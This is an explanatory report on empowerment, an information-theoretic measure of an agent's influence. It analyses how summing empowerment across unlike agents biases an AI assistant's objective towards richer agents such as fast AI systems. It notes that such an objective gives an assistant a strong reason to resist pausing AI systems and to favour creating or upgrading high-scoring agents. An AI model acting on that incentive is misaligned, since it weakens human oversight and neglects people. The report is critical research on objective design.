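# Capacity bias when an AI sums empowerment across many agents

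## What empowerment measures and why richer agents score higher

Empowerment is a quantity from information theory that measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence what the agent later senses. The agent may be an animal, a person, a robot or a piece of software. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced empowerment as a general-purpose drive for creatures and machines that have no particular task. Researchers have since proposed it as an objective for AI assistants, which would act to give the people they serve more influence over their surroundings.

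The simplest way for an assistant to combine many agents' scores is the plain sum, which adds up their bits without rescaling or weighting them. But an agent's score depends heavily on its body. An agent with greater sensorimotor richness, meaning more actions, finer sensors or more steps in a given time, can score many times higher than an agent with less. An aggregate objective may then favour an agent just because it is richer, whether or not it has the stronger claim to help. This tendency, called capacity bias, comes from how the score is built.

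### Acting, sensing and bits

The definition of empowerment starts with a loop. At each time step, an agent has a sensor reading and takes an action, which changes the state of the world and so produces the next reading. Someone in a dark room who flips a switch and sees the lamp come on has completed the loop once. The wiring and the power station matter only in how they affect which readings follow which actions.

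Information theory treats such a loop as a communication line. The action is the message at one end, the later sensor reading is the message at the other end, and the world is the cable between them. One bit is the information that settles a question with two equally likely answers, so a reading that reveals which of four equally likely buttons someone pressed carries 2 bits, and a reading that picks out one button from eight carries 3. The general quantity is the mutual information between action and reading:

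I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

Here H(S) is the entropy of the reading, or how uncertain it is before anyone looks, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the action.

Mutual information depends on habits as well as on wiring. Suppose the switch works perfectly but its owner turns the lamp on only one evening in ten. The lamp then carries about 0.47 bits an evening about the owner's choice (own calculation), because everyone already expects a dark window. Channel capacity does not depend on habits, because it is the most information the output can carry about the input over all ways of choosing the input. The working switch has a capacity of 1 bit, reached when the owner is equally likely to choose on or off. If faulty wiring made the lamp show the wrong state one time in ten, the capacity would be about 0.53 bits (own calculation), and if the switch were disconnected,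 it would be zero.

### The n-step definition and its limits

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions to its own sensors. A single action often shows little, so the usual version covers a horizon of n steps. The agent carries out a sequence of n actions, Aⁿ, starting at time t, and the output is the sensor reading after the last of them:

E = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ), with the maximum over all probability distributions p(aⁿ) of action sequences

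Empowerment is calculated for a particular starting state, so the same body can score high in an open field and low in a cupboard. It also measures what an agent could do from that state. The distribution over actions that achieves the maximum is used to calculate the score, and an agent that seeks empowerment does not choose its actions according to it. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, give the example of a cliff, where an agent may prefer a position from which it could jump but still not jump.

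In a noisy world the maximum usually takes an iterative procedure to find (the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which adjusts the probabilities of the action sequences round by round until the score settles). A deterministic world is much easier, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field, show. If every sequence leads to exactly one reading, then knowing the sequence leaves nothing uncertain. H(S|A) is zero and the mutual information is simply H(S). Entropy is greatest when all the possible readings are equally likely, and the agent can make them so: it picks one sequence for each reading it can reach and chooses among those sequences with equal chances. Therefore

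E = log₂(number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach)

Only outcomes that an agent can distinguish count towards its empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues point out that an agent with a hundred actions whose result always looks the same to it has no control at all, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two states it can tell apart has 1 bit.

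Empowerment has two upper limits, whether or not the world is noisy. An agent with a set A of actions has |A|ⁿ possible sequences of length n, and a sensor reading can't carry more information about the sequence than it takes to identify it, so empowerment is at most n·log₂|A| bits. A sensor with |S| possible readings can't carry more than log₂|S| bits, so empowerment can't exceed that either.

Empowerment is often well below the limit set by the number of possible action sequences. Klyubin and colleagues analyze an agent on an endless square grid that senses its own position and can step in four directions or stay put. After n steps it can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. Five steps give 61 cells, or about 5.93 bits, while the limit is 5·log₂5, or about 11.61 bits (own calculation). The score is lower because many of the 3,125 possible sequences end in the same cell, as left-then-right and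 right-then-left do.

### Where a high score comes from

Having more actions raises an agent's score if they lead to outcomes the agent can tell apart. In the best case, where every sequence of actions has its own outcome, doubling the number of available actions adds one bit per step. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person in front of a board of seven switches who can flip one switch or leave the board alone at each of three steps. Eight choices over three steps give 3·log₂8 = 9 bits.

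That figure also depends on what the person observes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole trajectories, meaning every state along the way, and let later actions respond to earlier results (the "closed-loop" form). The 2005 definition is "open-loop", with the whole sequence of actions fixed in advance, and it counts only the final state. If only the final position of the board counted, the order of the flips would not matter. There would be 64 possible results, so the figure would be 6 bits (own calculation), even though the switches and the person's fingers are the same.

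The grid shows the effect of sensing more cleanly. Klyubin and colleagues added a box that the agent could push. When the sensor registered only the agent's own position, the five-step score stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere. When it also registered the box, the score rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box. The agent's power over the world had not changed, but, as Salge and colleagues explain, it could now distinguish between world states that had been there all along. Sensing adds nothing without control, though. When the box was immovable, the scores were the same whether or not the agent perceived it.

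Salge and colleagues also consider an extreme case, an agent that senses every action it has taken in the past. Such an agent can tell all its action sequences apart, so its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sequences, wherever it stands. The grid agent's empowerment would rise from 5.93 to 11.61 bits (own calculation) if it sensed its past actions. This is relevant to software, because a program needs almost no resources to log its own actions.

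The remaining source of higher scores is the number of steps. In a 10 × 10 maze that Klyubin and colleagues mapped, the highest score was 2.32 bits at one step, 3.70 at two, 5.52 at five and 6.41 at ten. Growth slows there because the maze has only 100 cells, so no score can exceed log₂ 100, about 6.64 bits. Growth also slows on the endless grid. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv note in *Keep Your Options Open* (2008) that in a plain grid world with full observation, empowerment grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, although it jumps when something the agent can manipulate comes within reach.

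The limit n·log₂|A|, by contrast, grows in proportion to n, and so does the score of an agent whose action sequences never merge. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state their scores in bits per window of time steps and do not divide by the number of steps. If the window is a fixed length of clock time, an agent that takes twice as many steps in it has twice the limit, even with the same actions and sensors.

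### Continuous actions and sensors

Limbs, wheels and voices vary continuously, and counting outcomes no longer works. Without noise the capacity would be infinite, since an exact real number can hold unlimited information. Salge and colleagues therefore assume noise with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. They also limit the average power of the actions, because an agent that could act with any force at all could drown out any noise. If the sensed result is in addition roughly a linear function of the action, the channel splits into independent dimensions, and each of them adds

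½·log₂(1 + signal/noise) bits

where the signal is the power of the action as it arrives at the sensor and the noise is the variance it has to compete with. The maximum comes from dividing the available power among the dimensions in the best way, a calculation that engineers call water-filling.

An agent's total depends much more on how many separate things it can both control and sense than on the strength of its signal in each. A dimension whose signal power is 15 times its noise power gives 2 bits, and quadrupling the signal power adds slightly less than one bit. Ten such dimensions give 20 bits, or 6.6 bits if they split the signal power of one. These figures are my own calculations.

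*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the formula that shows each factor separately. One matrix selects the parts of the future state that the agent senses. Another records how sensitive the future state is to each control at each time step, so extra controls or time steps make it wider. The noise and the power budget enter separately. An agent can therefore score higher if it senses more, has more controls or time steps, faces less noise, or has a larger power budget.

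They also apply the formula to several agents at once, counting the other agents' actions as noise in each agent's channel. In one simulation, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums, and each pendulum's controller tried to maximise its own empowerment. When one pendulum was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there while the tendon held the weaker one back. When the right-hand pendulum instead acted to maximise the left-hand one's empowerment, the left-hand one swung upright in conditions where it could not have done so alone. Agents that share a world can therefore gain empowerment by reducing that of others, an effect separate from how the scores are added.

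### A measure for any body becomes an objective for assistants

The dependence on the body is deliberate. Designers of adaptive systems had to write a new utility function (a rule for scoring situations) for each system and task. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a single function that would apply to all species while adapting to the body and niche of each. They had noticed a pull towards having options in very different settings. Predators with better sensors and actuators hunt better, a high-ranking chimpanzee has more choice of mates, a person with money can do more things, and players of the board game Othello do well to keep many moves available. Their 2008 paper adds the example of the sugar concentration around a bacterium. Channel capacity measures options without reference to what they are for.

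Salge and colleagues list this universality among the measure's basic properties and suggest that it could in principle be used to compare different organisms, for instance to check whether a new sensor has left a digital creature more empowered than its ancestors. A score that rises with better equipment suits that question. Differences in equipment hardly matter when an agent is choosing where to go next, because it has the same body in all the futures it compares. Adding a hen's bits to a computer's bits, however, assumes that a bit is worth the same whoever holds it, and nothing in the definition supports that assumption. The 2005 paper summarizes its principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open", but a hen and a computer differ in almost every other respect.

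Salge and Polani extended empowerment from an agent's own options to someone else's. They wanted a substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics that a robot could follow without understanding words such as "harm", and they proposed three quantities for it to maximise. The robot's own empowerment stands in for self-preservation, and the human's empowerment stands in for the human's safety. Maximising the third quantity, the capacity of the channel from the human's actions to the robot's sensors, keeps the robot responsive to the human. To maximise human empowerment, the robot chooses its own actions to raise a score measured for the human.

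In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser beam crosses a person's path, and the robot can safely block it with its body. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot that maximises that empowerment will stand there, even though no one programmed a rule about lasers. The robot has this incentive only when the person is in a position to get past the beam. The person's empowerment is low when the robot is right beside them, because it is in their way. Salge and Polani present this as a heuristic secondary to the robot's main job, and don't claim that it fully accounts for ethical behaviour. They insist, however, that such a measure should work for many different bodies with little or no retuning.

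Later work moved from these demonstrations to trained assistants. *AvE* (2020) treated assistance in shared workspaces and shared control as an empowerment problem and tested the idea with real users. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trained assistants to increase "effective empowerment", the mutual information between a human's actions and future states during interaction with the robot.

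### A hen, a person and an AI system

Suppose an AI can help a caged hen, a person who controls everything through a single switch, or another AI system. An unimpaired person is included for comparison. The agents do not interact, their worlds are deterministic, and each action sequence leads to a different outcome that the agent can sense. Each agent's empowerment score is then exactly n·log₂|A| bits, where n is the number of actions in a sequence and |A| is the number of actions available at each step. The numbers are illustrative, and the scores were calculated for this report rather than taken from published results.

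| Agent and situation | Actions | Steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hen, caged | 1 | 5 | 0 bits |
| Hen, released | 4 | 5 | 10 bits |
| Person with a single switch | 2 | 5 | 5 bits |
| Same person with a better device | 16 | 5 | 20 bits |
| Unimpaired person | 16 | 5 | 20 bits |
| AI system | 1,024 | 20 | 200 bits |
| Same AI system with more compute | 1,024 | 24 | 240 bits |

All the horizons span the same length of clock time, in which the hen takes 5 steps and the AI system takes 20, or 24 with extra compute. At 20 steps, the AI system's empowerment is 200 bits, twenty times the released hen's 10. A factor of five comes from its actions (10 bits per step versus 2) and a factor of four from its speed. Sensing also limits empowerment. If the AI system's sensor had only 1,024 possible readings, its empowerment could be at most log₂|S| = 10 bits, the same as the hen's.

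The caged hen's single action is a simplification. A real hen in a cage can shift her feet and peck, but the example assumes that none of this changes what her sensors register. Her empowerment is therefore zero, the same as a dead hen's. Salge and colleagues remark that a score of zero is equivalent to death from the perspective of empowerment.

Assuming that no two sequences share an outcome overstates every agent's score. A released hen that took five steps on an open grid and sensed only her final position could end in 36 different cells, which gives 5.2 bits rather than 10 (own calculation). How much a real agent's score would fall depends on how someone lists its actions and sensor readings. The example keeps the assumption so that each score can be calculated from two numbers.

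The assisting AI can release the hen, give the person the better device, or add the compute to the AI system, but it can do only one of these. Adding the compute raises the plain sum of empowerment the most.

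## Which decisions a plain sum tilts towards the richer agent

An assistant that maximises the plain sum compares the totals its possible actions would lead to, so anything that is the same in every total doesn't affect its choice. In the running example, the gain is 10 bits from releasing the hen, 15 from giving the person the better device and 40 from adding the compute, so the assistant adds the compute.

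The assistant's choice depends on how much each intervention changes an agent's score, not directly on the AI system's existing 200 bits. If the system already had 2,000 bits and the compute still added 40, the assistant would make the same choice. If the compute allowed one extra step instead of four, it would add only 10 bits, and the assistant would buy the device. A richer agent gains more from some interventions and less from others.

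The plain sum also gives weaker agents some weight, so enough gains to them can outweigh a gain to a richer agent. Adding the compute counts as much as releasing four caged hens, so an assistant that could release five for the same cost would do that instead (own calculation). Giving the better device to three people who needed it would also outweigh the compute, by 45 bits to 40. The bias lies in the rate at which the sum trades one agent's gains against another's, because that rate depends on the agents' equipment.

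### One more outcome or one more step

Because the score is a logarithm, one more outcome adds log₂((k + 1)/k) bits for an agent that can already reach k. Going from 2 outcomes to 3 adds 0.585 bits, while going from 1,024 to 1,025 adds 0.0014, about 415 times less. An agent with 1,024 outcomes would need 512 more to gain as much as an agent going from 2 to 3 (own calculations). If an assistant hands out outcomes one at a time, the plain sum strongly favours whoever has the fewest.

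Giving an agent one more action has a similar effect, even though the agent can use it at every step. If the person's switch had a third position, the person's score would rise from 5·log₂2 to 5·log₂3, a gain of 2.92 bits. A 1,025th action would add only 0.028 bits to the AI system's score, although the system has 20 steps in which to use it.

Extra time has the opposite effect. Each additional step adds log₂|A| bits, which is 10 bits for the AI system and 2 for the released hen. The step multiplies the AI system's outcomes by 1,024 and the hen's by 4, and the logarithm turns this multiplication into addition, so the gain stays the same however many steps came before. The caged hen gains nothing from more time because she has only one available action.

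The table gives the change in bits for each agent (own calculations).

| Agent | One more action | One more step | Loss of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hen, caged | +5.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Person with a single switch | +2.92 | +1 | −5 |
| Hen, released | +1.61 | +2 | −10 |
| Unimpaired person | +0.44 | +4 | −20 |
| AI system | +0.03 | +10 | −200 |

Many upgrades multiply an agent's options rather than adding a single option. Doubling the number of available actions adds one bit per step, for a total of 5 bits for the released hen and 20 for the AI system. An assistant with ten such upgrades to hand out would give them all to the AI system, because the tenth would add as many bits as the first. Each upgrade also raises the value of extra time, so after all ten, the AI system would gain 20 bits from another step instead of 10.

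These results depend on the example's assumption that every sequence of actions has its own outcome. For the agent on the endless grid, a sixth step adds 0.48 bits and a twenty-first adds only 0.14 (own calculation), because many paths end in the same cell. A fast agent in a world like that gains little from more speed. A coarse sensor could also change the results. If it held the AI system to 10 bits, extra compute would add nothing, and the assistant would buy the device for the person. But a better sensor for the AI system could then add up to 190 bits, so a plain-sum maximiser would especially favour helping a rich agent held back by one bottleneck.

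### Losing agents and creating them

When an assistant can't save every agent, each agent's level of empowerment decides the outcome, because losing an agent removes its whole score from the sum. The AI system's 200 bits equal those of ten unimpaired people, so an assistant that maximised the plain sum would save the AI system rather than nine of them. An assistant that maximised the expected sum would be indifferent between saving one unimpaired person for certain and a one-in-ten chance of saving the AI system. It would also save one unimpaired person rather than three people who each rely on a single switch, so the bias also affects choices between people. Losing a caged hen would leave the sum unchanged, as would losing a million caged hens that nobody was going to release.

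Pausing the AI system for five of its twenty steps lowers the sum by 50 bits, more than the combined scores of two unimpaired people. An objective that counts AI systems this way therefore gives an assistant a strong reason not to pause them.

Pumo accepts part of this ranking in *A Framework for Agency Utilitarianism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay, which Pumo describes in its introduction as extremely speculative, proposes maximising agency for all beings, sentient or not. In a choice between two beings of very different intelligence, Pumo would save the more intelligent one, other things being equal, because it opens up more possibilities for everyone. But Pumo says the choice may go the other way if the more intelligent being is one of many near-identical copies and the other can't be brought back. In a plain sum, every running copy still counts for its full 200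 bits.

An AI maximising a plain sum compares actions by how much they change the total, so the size of the total is irrelevant. The death of an unimpaired person lowers the sum by 20 bits whether the total is a thousand bits or a trillion, and the AI would prevent it unless doing so lowered empowerment elsewhere by more than 20 bits. This is easy to overlook. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Jacob Cannell, 2022) argues that a safe AI mainly needs to empower humans. When a reader asked how such an AI would react to someone who decided to end their life, Cannell replied that an AI empowering all of humanity might accept some suicides because they would not lower the total much.

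A plain sum favours richer agents most when the assistant can decide which agents will exist. A new AI system like the one in the example adds 200 bits and a new free hen adds 10, so the assistant would create hens only if it could make more than twenty with the resources needed for one AI system. It would also have no reason to limit itself to useful designs. Cannell notes that in a world made of text, a simple echo command would nearly maximise the capacity from an agent's actions to its inputs. A program that writes 1,000 freely chosen bits to memory and reads them back has 1,000 bits of empowerment after one step, as much as fifty unimpaired people (own calculation). Cannell would instead measure influence on states of the world, which largely solves the echo problem but requires someone to decide which states count.

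Upgrades raise the same issue for existing people. Cannell thinks it plausible that an AI optimising for human empowerment would favour mind uploading and a smaller biological population. He also expects a truly altruistic AI to support upgrading the uploads. The plain sum would give an assistant a reason to do all this if uploads had more actions available than biological people or ran faster. The assistant might also raise the total by dividing one agent into several, depending on how the objective counts agents.

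### The case for adding bits

There are still good reasons to consider a plain sum. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, mention two problems with adding up people's utilities: a person's utility function is not unique, and "utility monsters" with unbounded utility can dominate the total. Empowerment avoids the first problem, since a bit is defined the same way for a hen as for a data centre and needs no conversion. The second problem remains, because the definition doesn't limit how many bits an agent can have.

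Bits also add up in a meaningful way. Suppose two agents do not affect each other. The uncertainty about their two readings together is at most the sum of the separate uncertainties:

H(S₁, S₂) ≤ H(S₁) + H(S₂)

For someone who knows both agents' actions, the uncertainty that remains is exactly the sum of what remains for each:

H(S₁, S₂|A₁, A₂) = H(S₁|A₁) + H(S₂|A₂)

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the mutual information for the pair can't exceed the sum of the two separate values. It equals that sum if the agents choose independently. So the pair's capacity is the sum of the two agents' capacities, with or without noise.

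In a deterministic world, an assistant that maximises the plain sum maximises the number of distinguishable futures that the agents could bring about between them. The released hen can reach 1,024 outcomes and the person with the single switch can reach 32, so the two have 1,024 × 32 = 32,768 possible joint outcomes. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 15, the sum of their scores in bits.

Because empowerment is logarithmic in the number of options, summing it ranks outcomes by the product of the agents' option counts, which favours balance. Two agents with five options each have 25 combinations, while a pair with two and eight options has 16, although both pairs have ten options in total. The plain sum therefore already gives an extra option less weight the more options an agent has. A defender of the plain sum can argue that adjusting it further in favour of weaker agents would count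 the same concern twice.

But this protection applies only when a decision adds a fixed number of options. Doubling the AI system's 2²⁰⁰ outcomes adds one bit, the same as giving the caged hen her first alternative to what she is doing now. The product also gives no special protection to an agent with no choice at all, because that agent contributes a factor of 1, which leaves the product unchanged.

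It also matters who can use the combined options. Heitzig and Potham require a person's power to add up across non-interacting parts of their life. This is reasonable, since someone who can choose a job and, separately, a home can have any combination of the two. They do not require power to add up across several people, and they note that another of their axioms makes this impossible. A hen and a computer do not choose a combination together, so neither has the 32,768 or more futures that the product counts. In the discussion of his essay, Cannell wonders whether it would be enough to compute empowerment as if humanity were a single coordinated "mega-agent". The plain sum does this for agents that don't interact, and the total doesn't depend on which part of the mega-agent has the control.

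A defender might add that a more capable agent can use its options to help others, as Pumo suggests, but the sum already counts any such benefits in the other agents' scores. In the running example the agents do not interact, so the extra compute helps only the AI system, yet the sum still favours giving it the compute.

A deeper difficulty is that equal amounts of influence may not have equal moral importance, even when measured in the same unit. *Equality of What?*, a 1979 lecture by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, makes this distinction for utility. One can choose each person's utility scale so that equal gains have equal social importance by definition. Few people will object to adding such numbers, but we learn little from the sum because the moral judgements were made in choosing the scales. If the numbers instead describe something about people, we need an argument for why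 what they describe matters morally. Bits of empowerment describe actions and sensors. A designer could rescale or weight them to match the agents' moral claims, but the result would no longer be a plain sum.

Economists have also proposed a common unit based on perception, the just noticeable difference, which is the smallest change a person can detect. Francis Edgeworth first suggested using it to compare people's utilities. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* shows that, under a very weak condition on society's preferences, society must maximise a weighted sum of utilities, with each person's weight equal to the inverse of their just noticeable difference. The paper associates these weights with the principle of one person, one vote, but halving a person's just noticeable difference doubles their weight. Among agents with very different senses, such a rule would favour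 finer perception, much as empowerment favours finer sensors.

### Sen's example and how far it applies

Sen had already used a simple example to show how adding can compound a disadvantage. In *On Economic Inequality* (1973), he considered how to divide a fixed income between two people, one of whom is disabled and gets half as much utility as the other from any given income. A utilitarian wants the largest total, and so moves income from one person to the other until a further unit would add the same utility for both. If the other person's utility from income y is u(y), the condition is

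½·u′(income of the disabled person) = u′(income of the other person)

where u′ is the utility added by one more unit of income. Since u′ falls as income rises, the disabled person must end up with less. *Distributive justice and utilitarianism (2017)*, a blog post about the example, says that the other person gets twice as much income. That ratio is right for logarithmic utility, but if utility were the square root of income, the other person would get four times as much (own calculation). The disabled person is then worse off twice over, with less income and less utility from each unit of it.

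Sen responded with the Weak Equity Axiom, which applies when one person is worse off than another whenever their incomes are equal. Under the version in *Rawls versus Bentham* (Sen, 1974), the best division of a fixed total income must not give the worse-off person less. The stricter 1973 version required that person to get more. The 1974 paper proves that the utilitarian rule violates even the milder version whenever one person's welfare is a fixed fraction of the other's at every income, as in the example. In his 1979 lecture, Sen called the axiom "unnecessarily demanding" as an argument against utilitarianism. He argued that to reject utilitarianism, it is enough to give some weight to a person's overall disadvantage as well as to how efficiently they turn income into utility, because utilitarians consider only the efficiency.

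Sen noted that his problem arises when a person has less utility overall and also gains less from an extra unit of income. A person with less utility may instead gain more from that unit, and a utilitarian would then favour them. Both cases occur when empowerment is summed. The person with the single switch has fewer bits than the AI system but gains more from an extra action, so the sum favours the person. The same person gains less from an extra step, so there the sum favours the AI system, as in Sen's example.

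The plain sum can leave the poorer agent with nothing, unlike the utilitarian in Sen's example, who still gives the disabled person a share because each extra unit of income adds less utility than the one before. Extra steps in the running example keep their full value, so an assistant with ten steps to divide between the person and the AI system would give all ten to the AI system. That yields 100 bits, compared with 10 if the person got all ten (own calculation).

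Heitzig and Potham consider dividing a resource between two people who convert it into power equally well. They think power could plausibly rise linearly with the resource, for instance if the resource is money that people use to pay others to make independent choices in their favour. Their own aggregate, which gives more weight to gains for the less powerful, would then favour an equal split. A plain sum would be indifferent between an equal split and giving everything to one person. If one person converted the money even slightly better, the sum would favour giving that person all of it (own calculation).

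Some agents can't convert a large resource into much empowerment. A reader of Cannell's essay tried to work out how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible, and couldn't. The reader used the example to argue that people have no robust concept of empowerment to extrapolate from, but it also shows that a plain-sum maximiser might spend little of a large budget on an animal with few actions.

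The parallel with Sen's example is weaker here because empowerment scores don't measure welfare. Sen's example stipulates that the disabled person is worse off, and everyone agrees that both people matter. But a free hen with only 10 bits may be doing perfectly well, and an AI system with a high score may have no wellbeing. One therefore can't apply the Weak Equity Axiom just by substituting bits for welfare. If the AI system has no interests, the plain sum's choice is worse than the utilitarian's choice in Sen's example, because the compute benefits nobody, whereas the income at least goes to someone who enjoys it.

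Sen's criticism of how a sum uses information does apply to empowerment. Sen pointed out in 1974 that utilitarianism uses only differences in welfare, while rules based only on the worst-off person use only levels, and Sen thinks it reasonable to consider both. A designer who calculates empowerment has both levels and differences of influence. In the assistant's case, the person starts at 5 bits and the AI system at 200, but the plain sum uses only the gains of 15 and 40.

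### Who has raised the problem for empowerment

Few authors have described this problem for empowerment itself. Heitzig and Potham observe that earlier work on empowerment does not account for aggregation across several humans, and they design their own aggregate to give the most powerful people little weight. However, they focus on inequality among humans and do not compare agents with different kinds of bodies. They also expect the question of who counts as human to cause difficulties when an objective covers very large populations.

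Cannell asks whether an AI that empowers others would include animals, aliens or even the dead, and answers "Maybe yes", depending on how broadly it recognises agency. He thinks broader conceptions of agency are probably more robust in the long term. But he does not say how to compare the empowerment of such different agents, and he acknowledges in the discussion that computing the aggregate may require an approximate solution to the problem of social decision-making.

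Pumo rejects simple addition. If agency added up linearly, Pumo argues, one could take a human apart, keep each cell alive in its own simulated environment, and lose no agency. With enough of these cells, the total would exceed the agency of all humanity. A plain sum of empowerment has this implication too, since twenty-one isolated cells with one bit each would outscore an unimpaired person (own calculation). Pumo holds instead that agency grows with connection, so no number of isolated cells could match a human. This stops large numbers of tiny agents from dominating the total, but it doesn't help a hen or a person with a single switch who has to compete with a highly connected AI system. By Pumo's standard, the AI system's connections would strengthen its claim further.

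## Choosing actions, sensors and time horizon for unlike agents

In the running example, the AI system scores 200 bits and the released hen scores 10, a ratio of 20 to 1. These scores depend on what the modeller counts as one action, how finely they distinguish outcomes, whose sensors they use, and whether they measure the horizon in steps or clock time. The definition of empowerment doesn't specify any of these, and other reasonable choices give very different ratios for the same two agents.

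### What counts as one action

The hen's four actions might be steps in four directions. A more detailed model could combine each direction with four head positions and four uses of the beak, which gives 64 actions, or 6 bits per step. If she can sense the result of each action, her score rises to 30 bits and the ratio falls to 6.7 to 1. A modeller could also decide that the AI system's 1,024 commands amount to only 16 distinct actions. The system would then score 80 bits, which is 8 times the hen's score in the simple model and 2.7 times her score in the detailed one (own calculations).

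Researchers who measure human behaviour also have to decide which differences between actions count. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed decades of experiments on how fast people process information, and counted only differences that matter to the task. They treat the extra force of a slightly harder keystroke as noise because the typist still produces the same text. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, an essay on brain–computer interfaces, notes that turning a Rubik's cube takes many small finger adjustments, but they all carry out a single choice of which face to turn.

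The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate" than Zheng and Meister's typical figure of 10 bits per second. A model that gave a person 20 joints, each with eight distinguishable positions and updated ten times a second, would allow up to 600 bits per second (own calculation).

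A modeller can use a typist's task to decide which differences to ignore. But a hen has no assigned task, and empowerment was designed to work without one. A modeller who leaves out the hen's head movements is therefore judging what matters to the hen.

### How finely to distinguish outcomes

In a continuous world, scores stay finite only if precision is limited. Shah and colleagues limit it by adding noise to the sensor. *C-STEP* (Daubt and Redder, 2026), a method for training robots to avoid collisions, instead uses the logarithm of the volume an agent can reach, so its scores depend on the unit of length.

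Suppose the hen can reach any point in 4 square metres of ground, while a drone flown by the AI system can reach any point in 64 cubic metres of air. At a resolution of one metre, the hen has 4 outcomes and the drone 64, so they score 2 and 6 bits, a ratio of 3 to 1. At one centimetre, the hen has 40,000 outcomes and the drone 64 million, so they score 15.3 and 25.9 bits. The ratio falls to 1.7 to 1, but the gap grows from 4 bits to 10.6 (own calculations).

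Each tenfold refinement adds log₂10, or about 3.32, bits of empowerment for every dimension the agent controls. With further refinement, the ratio of the two agents' empowerment approaches 3 to 2, the ratio of the numbers of dimensions they control. An agent that controls a thousand independent quantities would gain about 3,320 bits from each tenfold refinement.

Some decisions don't depend on the resolution. Doubling the hen's area adds one bit at either resolution, because the extra precision raises her score by the same amount before and after the doubling. But if the assistant must choose which agent to save, each agent's whole score counts, and finer resolution increases the drone's advantage. Finer resolution also raises the value of an upgrade that opens up a new dimension.

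Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, require anyone comparing the empowerment of different systems to hold the resolution or noise model fixed. This stops a modeller from using a fine grid for one agent and a coarse one for another. The comparison still isn't neutral, because a bacterium that stays within one square of a one-centimetre grid would score zero however much it swam.

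### Whose sensors to use

A modeller could use the full state of the world instead of the agent's own sensors. Takahashi and Hayashi call this "state empowerment" and ask researchers to say when they are using it. The hen's score is then no longer lowered when she fails to notice what she has changed, but it also includes changes that make no difference to her and influence over things no one cares about.

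A modeller could also measure both agents with the same instrument, though this doesn't guarantee equal treatment. If a camera can distinguish 1,024 scenes, neither agent can score more than 10 bits, and the ratio of their scores could be 1 to 1. But if the AI system changes only files that never appear on camera, it scores zero (own calculations).

When outcomes are described in text, it is hard to decide which ones are the same. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, give the example of "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2", which describe one state but count as two in a method that counts strings. They trained an estimator that maps texts with the same meaning to similar lists of numbers. When they reworded the observations in text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, its empowerment estimates stayed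 close to the correct values, while direct counting made much larger errors.

If the AI system's 1,024 actions were 32 messages in 32 wordings each, half of its bits would come from wording. Counting only the content would reduce its score to 100 bits and the ratio to 10 to 1 (own calculation). Song and colleagues' measure would not give a score comparable with the hen's, because it averages the information between an action and a later state under the model's actual behaviour instead of maximising it over all the ways the model could behave.

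### Steps or clock time

The running example gives both agents the same clock time, so the AI system's speed accounts for a factor of four in the 20 to 1 ratio. If both got five steps instead, the AI system would score 50 bits and the hen 10, a ratio of 5 to 1. With equal clock time, if the system were a thousand times as fast as the hen, the ratio would be 5,000 to 1 (own calculations).

Giving every agent the same number of steps therefore hides differences in speed, which may appeal to a designer worried about capacity bias, but the scores then depend on how the designer defines a step. Suppose the AI system enters each command as ten binary keystrokes. If each keystroke counts as a step, five steps give it only 5 bits, half the hen's score. With equal clock time, dividing commands into keystrokes changes nothing, because 20 commands take 200 keystrokes and the total is 200 bits either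 way (own calculations). Clock time gives a more stable comparison, but it counts speed in full.

The length of the time horizon matters too. Salge and colleagues note that with a one-step horizon, an agent whose room has walls one step away scores the same as an agent in an open field. A hen in the middle of a 3 × 3 pen, who can step in four directions or stay put, can reach five cells in one step, the same as outside, so releasing her adds nothing to her score. Over five steps she can reach 9 cells in the pen and 61 outside, so release adds 2.76 bits (own calculation). A very long horizon can also be a problem in a small world. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent able to reach every state from every other has the same empowerment everywhere, so the score no longer distinguishes good positions from bad.

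Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, studied linear systems with Gaussian noise and found that capacity levels off as the time horizon grows. The effects of an agent's actions fade in such a system, so only recent actions affect the final reading. How recent they must be depends on the system's time constant, which measures how quickly the effects fade.

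For example, suppose an agent's push loses half its effect with every step, and the signal power of one push is 15 times the sensor noise. If the power limit applies to each step, the agent's empowerment is 2 bits after one step, 2.92 after five, and at most 2.97 over any horizon. An AI system that adds 10 bits per step to a permanent file would score 17 times as high as this agent after five steps and 67 times as high after twenty (own calculations). So even when agents act at equal speed, a longer horizon favours those whose effects last.

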